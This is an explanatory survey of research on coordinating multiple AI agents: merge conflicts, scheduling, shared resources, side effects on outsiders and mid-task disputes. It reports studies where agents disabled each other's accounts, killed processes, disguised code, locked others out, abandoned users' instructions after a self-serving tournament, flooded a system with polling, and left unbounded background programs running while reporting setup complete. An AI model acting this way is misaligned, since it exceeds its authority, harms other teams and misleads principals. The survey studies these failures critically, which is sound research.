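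*CooperBench* has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents work in separate workspaces to add different features to the same code. They can message each other, and a message arrives by the recipient's next step. The agents succeed if the merged code passes both features' tests. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' solutions to the two features conflict, though a joint solution always exists.

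Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise the success rate. When agents sent a plan in their first turn, 29.4% of their runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what those lines should do. In one case, the agents divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, and the result failed.

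The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. The rest were failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Those models are now old, but Opus 4.8 shows a similar gap in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. Neither those tests nor *CooperBench* shows how often agents clash in ordinary projects.

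### Scheduling tasks by what they change

If agents would learn about a clash too late to avoid it, someone can check for clashes before the agents start work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a list of the files it will write, called its *scope*, and a list of the interfaces it uses. An interface is whatever other code relies on, such as a function's name or the format of its data.

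Suppose the shop has four changes to make to its software.

| Task | Writes | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort customers without regard to capital letters | customer file | |
| 2. Add a monthly total to the sales report | report file | invoice file |
| 3. Store invoice amounts in cents instead of dollars | invoice file | |
| 4. Let staff sort customers in descending order | customer file | |

If four agents start together, tasks 1 and 4 will probably conflict textually. Tasks 2 and 3 will merge cleanly, but the report will read 1,250 cents as $1,250. Muku's planner avoids both problems:

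1. It looks for tasks that use something another task changes. Task 2 uses the invoice format that task 3 changes, so task 3 must merge before task 2.
2. It makes the first task listed for each file the owner of that file. Task 1 therefore owns the customer file. The planner flags task 4, which writes to the same file, and task 2, which must adapt to the new format.
3. It sets the merge order by repeatedly taking the earliest task on the list that isn't waiting for another. It takes task 1, passes over task 2, takes task 3, and then takes tasks 2 and 4. The order is 1, 3, 2, 4.
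4. It goes through the tasks in this order and puts each in the first batch where no other task writes the same file. Tasks 1, 3 and 2 form one batch, and task 4 goes in another.

If each task takes 10 minutes and merging takes no time, the schedule takes 20 minutes instead of the 40 needed to do the tasks one at a time. Task 2 can run alongside task 3 only if the agent doing task 2 already knows the new format. If nobody will know the format until task 3 finishes, task 2 can move to the second batch, and the total is still 20 minutes.

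Here $\sigma(w)$ denotes the files that task $w$ writes, and $c(w)$ denotes what it uses. Two tasks $w_i$ and $w_j$ may run together only if $\sigma(w_i) \cap \sigma(w_j) = \varnothing$, and $w_i$ must merge before $w_j$ if $\sigma(w_i) \cap c(w_j) \neq \varnothing$. This works only if the dependencies have no loops. If tasks 2 and 3 each changed something that the other used, no merge order would work, and it would be safer to give both to one agent.

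Muku tested the planner on a set of scenarios called NP-Bench. The merged code worked in one of nine scripted scenarios when agents had no coordination, in four when they were warned after another agent's edit, and in all nine with the planner. Warnings were enough when tasks ran one after another, but came too late when tasks ran at the same time. The simulated agents always followed the plan, so the nine successes test the schedule but are little evidence of how real agents would perform.

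Live agents then worked on a change like the one from dollars to cents. Without coordination, or with a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file, every run failed. With the planner, Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5. But the planner also told the agent the exact new format. Xia and colleagues got most of their failing runs to succeed with a message alone, so knowing the format may account for much of the improvement.

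In a separate test, 5 agents were told to leave a colleague's file alone, and all 5 put their code in a new file instead. A new file wouldn't help with task 4 in the shop example, which has to change the same line as task 1. The agent on task 4 should start from the merged code and preserve what task 1 did.

The biggest limitation is that Muku wrote the scopes by hand. A plan based on an incomplete list can still lead to a clash. In the price example, the agent that added bulk updates would have had to declare that it relied on how the program looked up prices, which it had no obvious reason to mention. So the merged code still needs to be tested as a whole.

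### Checking declared changes before agents write

In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), a language model predicts and declares which parts of which files each task will change before any coding starts. A control program then lets compatible tasks run in parallel and runs overlapping ones one at a time.

The system's strict version reserves everything in the declaration. The selective version reserves only the changes that the declaration lists as definite. An agent can claim a change listed as possible when it needs to, but the system stops the run if the agent tries to change anything outside the declaration.

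Nikolaev tested both arrangements on 30 pairs of features from *CooperBench*, half of which had a known conflict. Each pair ran three times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Both features work | Success on conflicting pairs | Success on other pairs | Runs where agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted parallel work | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Claim Plane, strict | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
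| Claim Plane, selective | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

The strict version more than doubled the success rate, but only because it made agents take turns in nearly every run, including 93.3% of runs without a known conflict. Making every pair take turns worked equally well and needed no declarations. Nikolaev estimates that an average run would take 188 seconds with the strict version, 181 with agents always taking turns and 134 with agents working in parallel.

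The selective version identified more accurately which pairs needed to take turns, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to make an undeclared change. In 45 of those cases, the declaration included the right file but not the right part of it. The model predicted which files a task would affect much better than which lines. Agents also discover necessary changes as they work, so a practical system must let them extend a declaration and have it checked again.

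### Sharing a live workspace

Agents can edit the same files and see each other's changes as they happen, instead of merging separate copies at the end. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) built a workspace that combines simultaneous edits character by character, much as a shared online document does. This prevents lost edits, but the combined code may not work. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same point, the workspace keeps both and the program breaks.

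Agents therefore claim a file before they write to it, and the system rejects a claim if another agent already holds the file. To show why this is needed, Cho and Lee calculate how often agents would collide if each of $N$ agents picked one of $K$ files at random:

$$p = 1 - \prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right).$$

If agents each pick one of five files at random, two agents have a 20% chance of picking the same file, and with four agents the chance that at least two pick the same file is 81%. Agents that share a task will probably collide more often, because they tend to need the same files.

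Cho and Lee then compared six ways of building a financial ledger program with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of the model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design and coding phases, one after another | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents in separate workspaces, files combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace | 0.575 | 11 |
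| Shared workspace, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| AgentRoom, with claims and messages as well | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents in separate workspaces did worse than one, partly because one agent's version of a file could silently replace the other's. The full AgentRoom did clearly better than separate workspaces with the same computing budget. It also beat the single agent, but that result is harder to interpret because two agents used more computing in the same time. The gain from adding claims and messages to a shared workspace could be due to chance because there were so few runs.

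AgentRoom's more robust benefit was that its agents rarely gave up. Across three models and four tasks, 31% of single agents stopped early, typically leaving only one file, compared with 5% of pairs. Adding more agents lowered the average score for the ledger, to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. The agents in all these tests were building one program together, so the results may not apply to agents with separate principals.

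The claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file that another has claimed. Cho and Lee kept them advisory because agents sometimes helped by ignoring a claim. In one run, an agent corrected an error in a teammate's file, which a strict lock would have prevented. If the agents worked for rival principals, the same freedom would let one damage another's work.

### What separation costs

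Agents can avoid collisions by interacting as little as possible. Anthropic observed this in swarms of 10 to 80 agents that worked for 12 hours to build text-based games. Each agent submitted changes to be merged into a shared program, and Anthropic measured what share of these changes the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files.

The second measure, *code sharing*, takes each file an agent worked on and finds the proportion that others wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more. If an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another, its score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent whose files nobody else touches scores 0.

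In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. They often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but only because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their work. All the swarms produced poor games, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the agents made something good.

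The swarms that kept apart had fewer conflicts, but a count of conflicts leaves out several benefits of working together that they gave up. An agent that never looks at another agent's files can't correct that agent's mistakes or reuse its work. Two agents that both need to check email addresses may each write the same check. Separation can also slow work down, as it did when Claim Plane made agents take turns on tasks that didn't conflict.

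Strict separation is a good default when tasks have little to do with each other, because it gives up little and needs no communication. When two tasks depend on a common interface, the agents can still work in separate files, but they need to know beforehand what the interface will look like. When both tasks have to change the same lines, separation isn't possible, and one agent should either do both tasks or finish its own before the other agent starts.

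Agents can sometimes work this out themselves if they have enough information. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's full request, 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs named an owner for the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, although agents may also have found it easier to agree on an owner when the tasks were easier. In 15% of the conversations, one agent wrote code for both requests and the other withdrew. This is reasonable for two agents, but with many, one agent would do most of the work.

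Dividing files between agents cannot reconcile incompatible goals. Three Anthropic agents had to rewrite the same software in different languages, and each needed its own version to be the one in use. Separate workspaces would only have postponed their conflict.

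## Sharing limited resources and sparing those outside the agreement

Boundaries prevent agents from interfering with each other only when there are enough resources to divide. If every agent needs the same test machine or the same daily email allowance, giving each its own files doesn't prevent conflict. They have to agree on how many may use the resource at once, and in what order.

### A congestion example

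Suppose several agents run jobs on one machine. An agent running alone produces 1 unit of work an hour, and each additional agent lowers every agent's output by 0.1. With $N$ agents, each produces $1 - 0.1(N-1)$ units an hour.

| Agents on the machine | Output of each | Total output | Loss that the last arrival causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
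| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Total output peaks at 3.0 with five or six agents, and ten agents together produce no more than one would alone. But the tenth agent still gains 0.1 by joining, and no agent gains by leaving, so the number of agents doesn't fall on its own.

Robotics researchers were studying this effect in the 1990s. Goldberg and Mataric (1997), in *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, used interference between robots to guide the design of their control programs. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, modelled robots that compete for floor space while collecting objects. In their simpler task, where the robots don't have to carry the objects home, a larger group collects more in total but each robot collects less. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent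 Systems* describes an extreme case in which the arena is so crowded that the robots spend all their time avoiding one another and bring nothing home.

*Adaptive robot coordination using interference metrics* measures interference as the total time robots spend resolving conflicts over space. Groups with more interference were less productive. This measure is easier to apply than the definition used so far because it doesn't require knowing what a robot would have achieved alone. Software agents can also crowd each other. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, the agents merged a smaller share of their changes as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80.

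### A fee equal to the loss

Let $q(N)$ be the output of each agent when $N$ are present, and $T(N)$ the total. The last agent to arrive adds its own output and lowers everyone else's:

$$T(N) - T(N-1) = q(N) - (N-1)\,[\,q(N-1) - q(N)\,].$$

The amount subtracted is the loss to the others, which in the example is $0.1(N-1)$. If the newcomer must pay a fee equal to this loss, its profit equals the change in total output, so it joins only when joining raises the total. The fifth agent produces 0.6 and pays 0.4. The sixth produces 0.5 and pays 0.5, so it gains and loses nothing by joining. The seventh would produce 0.4 and pay 0.6.

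Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. VCG payments follow the same principle, since each agent receives the amount its presence saves the others.

The fee can leave every agent better off if the money is shared out again. Suppose ten agents want the machine, each user pays a flat 0.6 an hour, and an organiser divides the money equally among all ten. Five agents use the machine. Each produces 0.6, pays 0.6 and receives 0.3, a tenth of the 3.0 collected. The five that stay away also receive 0.3, so every agent ends up with 0.3, compared with 0.1 when all ten use the machine. A sixth user would produce 0.5, pay 0.6 and receive 0.36, leaving it with 0.26, less than the 0.3 it would get by staying away. The fee has to be somewhat higher than the 0.5 the sixth agent would produce because each user gets a tenth of its own payment back.

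### Quotas, priorities and turns

A *quota* that admits five agents produces the same total without any payments, but someone has to choose the five. The choice matters if the work differs in value. Suppose a unit of output is worth \$3 to five of the agents and \$1 to the other five. A lottery for the five places yields work worth \$6 an hour on average. A fee of \$1.50 yields \$9 without the organiser having to ask which agents are in which group, because a low-value agent could earn at most \$1 and stays away, while the fifth high-value agent still earns \$1.80 before paying the fee.

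*Priorities* also yield \$9 if the organiser knows whose work is worth most. If the organiser has to ask the agents, each has a reason to call its own work urgent. Under a fee, a wealthy principal may outbid a poorer one whose need is greater.

With *turns*, two groups of five could use the machine in alternate hours. Each agent would average 0.3 an hour, the same as under the fee with refunds, and no money would change hands, but some work would have to wait. The shop with an allowance of 12,000 emails could send all 5,000 bill reminders and 7,000 newsletters today, then the other 3,000 newsletters tomorrow. Turns work less well for a test that has to finish before a release.

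Equal shares can also be wasteful when jobs are worth nothing until they are finished, like the overnight jobs in the token-budget experiment, so such jobs need to be ranked by priority.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make crowding worse because they often choose the same thing. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

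In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had polled less often, so the figures don't show how much work the polling prevented. A fee or a limit on requests is most useful when, as here, sending one takes almost no effort.

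Adding a second, identical machine to the example shows how much output agents can lose by reasoning alike. Ten agents split evenly between the two machines produce 6.0 in total. If they all choose the same machine, they produce 1.0, and they still produce 1.0 if they then notice the crowd and all move to the other. If each agent tosses a coin instead, it shares its machine with 4.5 others on average, and the expected total is 5.5. Random choice recovers most of the loss without any messages. The coin toss should come from a random number generator, since copies of a model that try to choose "at random" may favour the same answer.

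Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules for using a resource, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate.

### Getting agents to hold back

A resource that regrows adds another difficulty, because overuse today leaves less for tomorrow. Suppose five agents fish in a lake where the stock doubles each month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Each agent can take 10 tonnes every month, since the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and another catch of that size would empty the lake the next month.

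In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested language models on problems like this in a simulation called GovSim. Most models used up the resource, and even the most successful kept it from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important when they succeeded. Those models are now old, but newer ones don't limit their use by default either.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one game, each of three players can keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each player gets 1.5, but a player who keeps its point while the others contribute gets 2.

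The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, then compared several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% means everyone is selfish and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
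| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partners change, and agents see their partners' past moves and those of earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| Partners change, and agents see only their partners' past moves | 32% | not measured |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Agents may let a mediator choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

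In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although selfishness by everyone is also stable. The differences therefore come from how the models behaved. More information about reputation made cooperation less common, and agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

The payments resemble an entry fee that the agents set themselves. Each agent proposed a contract, the group voted, and the experiment enforced the winning contract. Without someone to enforce payments, a designer could not count on the same result. The games were also small, with two or three players and no shared stock to deplete, so they test willingness to cooperate better than skill in managing a shared resource. In a separate coordination game, contracts did not help the two weakest models.

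### Work that never ends

An agent can also waste a resource by never stopping. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own computers, email accounts and chat channels. One researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. Their exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and one set up a scheduled task to keep checking for new messages.

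This was a deliberate test. In an earlier incident that looked like an endless loop, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. And 60,000 tokens over nine days is a small amount. The background programs the agents left running are more worrying. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file that its own checks would alter, the agent started two programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly predicted that this would waste resources, but it left the two programs running.

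In another test, a researcher filled an agent's mail server with about ten emails of 10 megabytes each. The agent didn't warn its owner about the growing load. A time limit on every background task and a storage limit for each sender would have contained these problems.

### Penalising harm to outsiders

The owner of that mail server had no part in the exchange that filled it. Agents can likewise agree on a fee or a rota that harms people outside the agreement, as the sellers that fixed prices harmed their customers. These people can't refuse a deal when they aren't part of the negotiation, so some researchers build concern for outsiders into an agent's reward.

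Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. One version changes the reward that the agent receives for its last action, which takes it from state $s$ to a final state $s'$:

$$r_{\text{neg}} = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big).$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for action $a$, and $s_0$ is the agent's starting state. Each $V$ is a guess at the total reward an outsider can expect from a given state, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that guess. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and the outsiders'. Since $V(s_0)$ is fixed, the agent loses reward if it leaves an outsider worse off than at the start, but earns nothing extra for leaving one better off.

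A related version also rewards help. Alamdari and colleagues tested it on two agents that each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent received its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the second agent's.

| Weight $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
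| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 and the second gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile when $90\alpha_2$ exceeds 1. Letting the second agent go first loses the first 8 and gains the second 8, which is worthwhile only if the weight $\alpha_2$ is above 1.

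A small weight is enough here because the agent gives up so little to do the favour. It would not keep the tenth agent off the crowded machine. With a weight of 0.1, that agent would count the 0.9 of damage it causes as 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 it gains. A weight of 1 would lead it to the same choice as the entry fee, because it would then count the whole loss as its own.

Too large a weight can also cause harm. In another example, an agent that weighted a neighbour's garden ten times as heavily as its own reward spent 50 points on a fence, and the fence forced a third agent to take a longer route. A negative weight would reward the agent for doing damage.

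### Choosing what to compare with

An agent judged by comparing the final state with the starting state can be blamed for something it didn't do. If the billing agent uses up the email allowance while the records agent is working, customers are worse off than when the records agent started, but the records agent didn't cause that. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing is never penalized. It averages the losses over several imagined sets of goals and subtracts the average from the reward.

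That protects an innocent agent, but it also excuses one that ignores a problem it could easily fix. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in a small grid world, where an assistant helped one user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but left it there because the user never needed to reach that corner.

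Sometimes agents cause harm only in combination. For example, two agents may use up a budget that would have had enough left for a third if only one of them had drawn on it. If each agent's fee equals the loss that would have been avoided without it, both pay for the whole loss and the organiser collects twice the damage. If they split a single charge instead, each may find its share worth paying. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that are harmless alone but cause damage together. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty, then divides it among the robots by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if they had acted differently.

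### When the outsiders' goals are unknown

Yang and colleagues avoid guessing what a bystander wants by measuring how much control it has. Their measure, *empowerment*, is the amount of information that the bystander's actions give about what happens next. Someone locked in a room with a key has more empowerment than someone locked in without one, whether or not either wants to leave. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's total empowerment when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, the loss is

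$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in these experiments an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts and varied the assistant's abilities and objectives. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from the same assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it worked out the user's goal and served it directly, and in 27% when it tried to maximise the user's empowerment. The grids measured only five squares by five, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders, but they show that the choice of objective can matter more than the layout.

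The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this training increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

### Language models and absent teams

Agents built on language models can harm outsiders while trying to help each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of agents work on shared code that an absent team also relied on. An agent sometimes did another a favour by changing a file that it owned, such as a settings file. In some tasks, the obvious change would break the absent team's service, though a safe alternative existed. Across four models, 43.7% of favours in these tasks broke the service. Claude Sonnet 5.5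 almost never broke it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash broke it in up to 75% of its favours.

The researchers then tried two remedies with GPT-6-Luna: penalising harmful favours and reporting the damage after each task. The reports either listed all the files that the agents had edited or identified the change that caused the damage. The third column below is the product of the first two.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with harm | Requesting agent succeeded |
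|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Exact cause of the damage | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

Each favour was safer when agents were told the exact cause of the harm than when they faced a penalty, but they also did more favours, so harm occurred in about the same number of tasks under both remedies. Reporting the cause worked better overall because the agents finished more of their own work. Neither remedy prevents the first accident, since agents learn of the damage only after causing it.

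### What the agent must know about outsiders

Each method replaces the outsiders' consent with information about them, and the information differs.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Penalty for lowering outsiders' expected reward | their likely goals, and how well they could pursue them from each state |
| Penalty for reducing their control | the actions open to them, and how those actions change the world |
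| Shared blame for joint harm | the total damage from each combination of the agents' behaviour |
| Reports of damage | a test for everything that outsiders rely on |

Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning about outsiders by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they leave open how to obtain realistic estimates. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that when several agents are at work, the designer needs to know how each agent's side effects change the behaviour and rewards of the others. Measuring outsiders' control does not require knowing their goals, but Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know the possible actions of many different bystanders.

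Someone also has to decide how much each outsider counts. One person's loss of 10 points may not be comparable with another's, and there is no neutral way to set the weights. Tests are the most practical option for shared software, because an absent team can write tests in advance for what its service needs, and the agents can run them before making a change. The shop's customers can't write such tests, so the shop would have to set limits for them, such as a maximum number of emails a week to any one person.

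## Handling conflicts that appear after work has begun

Even a designer who gives every agent a scope and tests the merged code will miss some conflicts. A principal may change a request halfway through, or another team may start agents that nobody mentioned. An agent then learns of the conflict from its effects, such as a file that has reverted to an old version or a program that has stopped running, and its response can do more damage than the original conflict.

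### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic studied such responses in the August 2026 experiment where three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python backend, one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

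With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised some of their own code. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out. It recognised that this could harm "real colleagues", but worried that an endless fight would make the system unusable.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

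| Ending | Definition |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent settles the matter by taking away the others' access |
| Withdrawal | all the agents but one refuse to continue |
| Truce | all the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| None | the agents haven't settled the conflict when time runs out |

With Mythos 5, all but two or three episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours.

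In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. But in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these as truces, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents avoided force. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and may use force sooner.

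The experiment is weak evidence of how often such fights happen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers chose incompatible tasks and gave the agents full administrative rights, a combination that is rare in ordinary use. Anthropic says only that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test. All the models tested were versions of Claude, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. It reports that one of them, Mythos 5.1, misbehaves less than Mythos 5 in a general audit, but that result can't show how the model would act in this situation.

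### Why undone work looks like an attack

When an agent's work keeps disappearing, the agents overwriting it may share its goal. Anthropic gave a team of agents the shared goal of compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

An agent that repeatedly overwrites another's work isn't much more likely to be hostile than one that does it once. Suppose the affected agent thinks a conflicting request is nine times as likely as sabotage to be the cause. If either cause would lead the other agent to overwrite the work every time, the odds are still nine to one after the tenth overwrite. Damage that serves no plausible task, or that continues after the agents have explained their instructions to each other, is better evidence of sabotage.

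Retaliation destroys this evidence. Once one agent has disabled another's account, the second agent is right to think that someone is working against it, and its response will confirm the same belief in the first. In the migration experiment, the agents were mistaken when they first believed this, but their retaliation made it true.

An agent that asks for an explanation must also judge whether the answer is honest. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The agent could detect the lies only by comparing reports that overlapped. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. If agents keep a history of their changes, checking it is safer than relying on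 another agent's account.

### The tournament

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents devised a way to settle the dispute, agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the one that performed best. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent expected Rust to win, called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

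A measurable test can look neutral even though the choice of test decides the result. The following figures are invented.

| Test | Rust | Go | TypeScript | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 900 | 700 | 300 | Rust |
| Seconds needed to build the program | 60 | 5 | 20 | Go |
| Hours of training that the staff need | 80 | 40 | 10 | TypeScript |

Each agent could propose the test that it would win and defend it as relevant. The users might reasonably care about any of the three, or about something else, such as a contract that requires TypeScript. If speed was what they all cared about, the tournament gave a good result. But nobody asked the users, and the agents had no other way to find out what mattered to them.

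Drawing lots would at least have given each language an equal chance, but two agents would still have abandoned their instructions without permission.

### Authority to concede

The losers' decision can be defended, because continuing the fight would probably have left every user without a working backend. By the usual definition, the tournament may therefore have been individually rational for every user. But almost any settlement looks good compared with an endless fight, and the agents could instead have stopped fighting, left the Python version in use and asked the users what to do.

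*The Agents Called a Truce* describes the result as a successful truce and a failed delegation. It argues that the right to judge whether a task was complete had passed from the users to the agents. A principal who knows that an agent is willing to compromise still doesn't know what it may give away. Changing the method or waiting ten minutes usually does the principal little harm, while dropping part of the job does more, and dropping the goal leaves the principal with nothing.

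A principal can set these limits in advance. Let $A_i$ be the set of deals that agent $i$'s principal has authorised. The agents may then settle a dispute themselves only with a deal in

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

Suppose the shop's newsletter agent is allowed to postpone up to 4,000 emails until tomorrow, and the billing agent isn't allowed to postpone any. They can agree to postpone 3,000 newsletters, which brings the day's mail within the shop's limit. If the newsletter agent could postpone only 2,000, the agents could not reach an authorised deal, and someone in charge would have to decide. In the migration experiment, each of the three agents had an instruction to use a different language, so there was no language that all three were authorised to accept.

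With narrow limits, agents will refer more disputes to people, who may be asleep. Principals can reduce the resulting delays by agreeing on what happens if nobody answers. Restoring the version from before the conflict is a safer fallback than keeping the latest one, which would reward whichever agent overwrote the others last.

### What an agent should do

The procedure below uses another case from the shop. The billing agent reminded 2,000 customers and recorded the date beside each name, but an hour later the dates were gone.

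1. *Stop.* The billing agent stops sending reminders, since it might contact people twice. It saves a copy of the list as it now stands but doesn't overwrite anything.
2. *Identify the other party and its instructions.* The list's history shows that the records agent replaced it. The billing agent asks why, and learns that the records department wants duplicates merged. It checks this against the shop's list of assigned tasks.
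3. *Disclose one's own instructions.* The billing agent explains that it is sending reminders and needs the dates to avoid repeating them.
4. *Restore the damage.* The records agent still has the old list, so it copies the 2,000 dates into the merged one. Each agent repairs what it changed itself, because it knows those changes best.
5. *Propose terms within one's authority.* The billing agent offers to wait 20 minutes while the records agent finishes the merge.
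6. *Refer the rest to a human.* The records agent also has an instruction to delete customers who haven't ordered for a year, but some of them owe money. Neither agent may decide this. They send both department heads one message with both instructions and the possible choices, and leave those customers alone until someone replies.

The evidence is strongest for identifying and disclosing instructions. Anthropic found that agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the cause was conflicting instructions rather than hostility. It suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. This evidence is only correlational, since Anthropic didn't compare agents told to explain themselves with agents that weren't. Mediratta and colleagues' experiments on shared code give more direct support, since agents that saw each other's full request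 did much better. However, those requests could always be satisfied together, unlike the three migrations.

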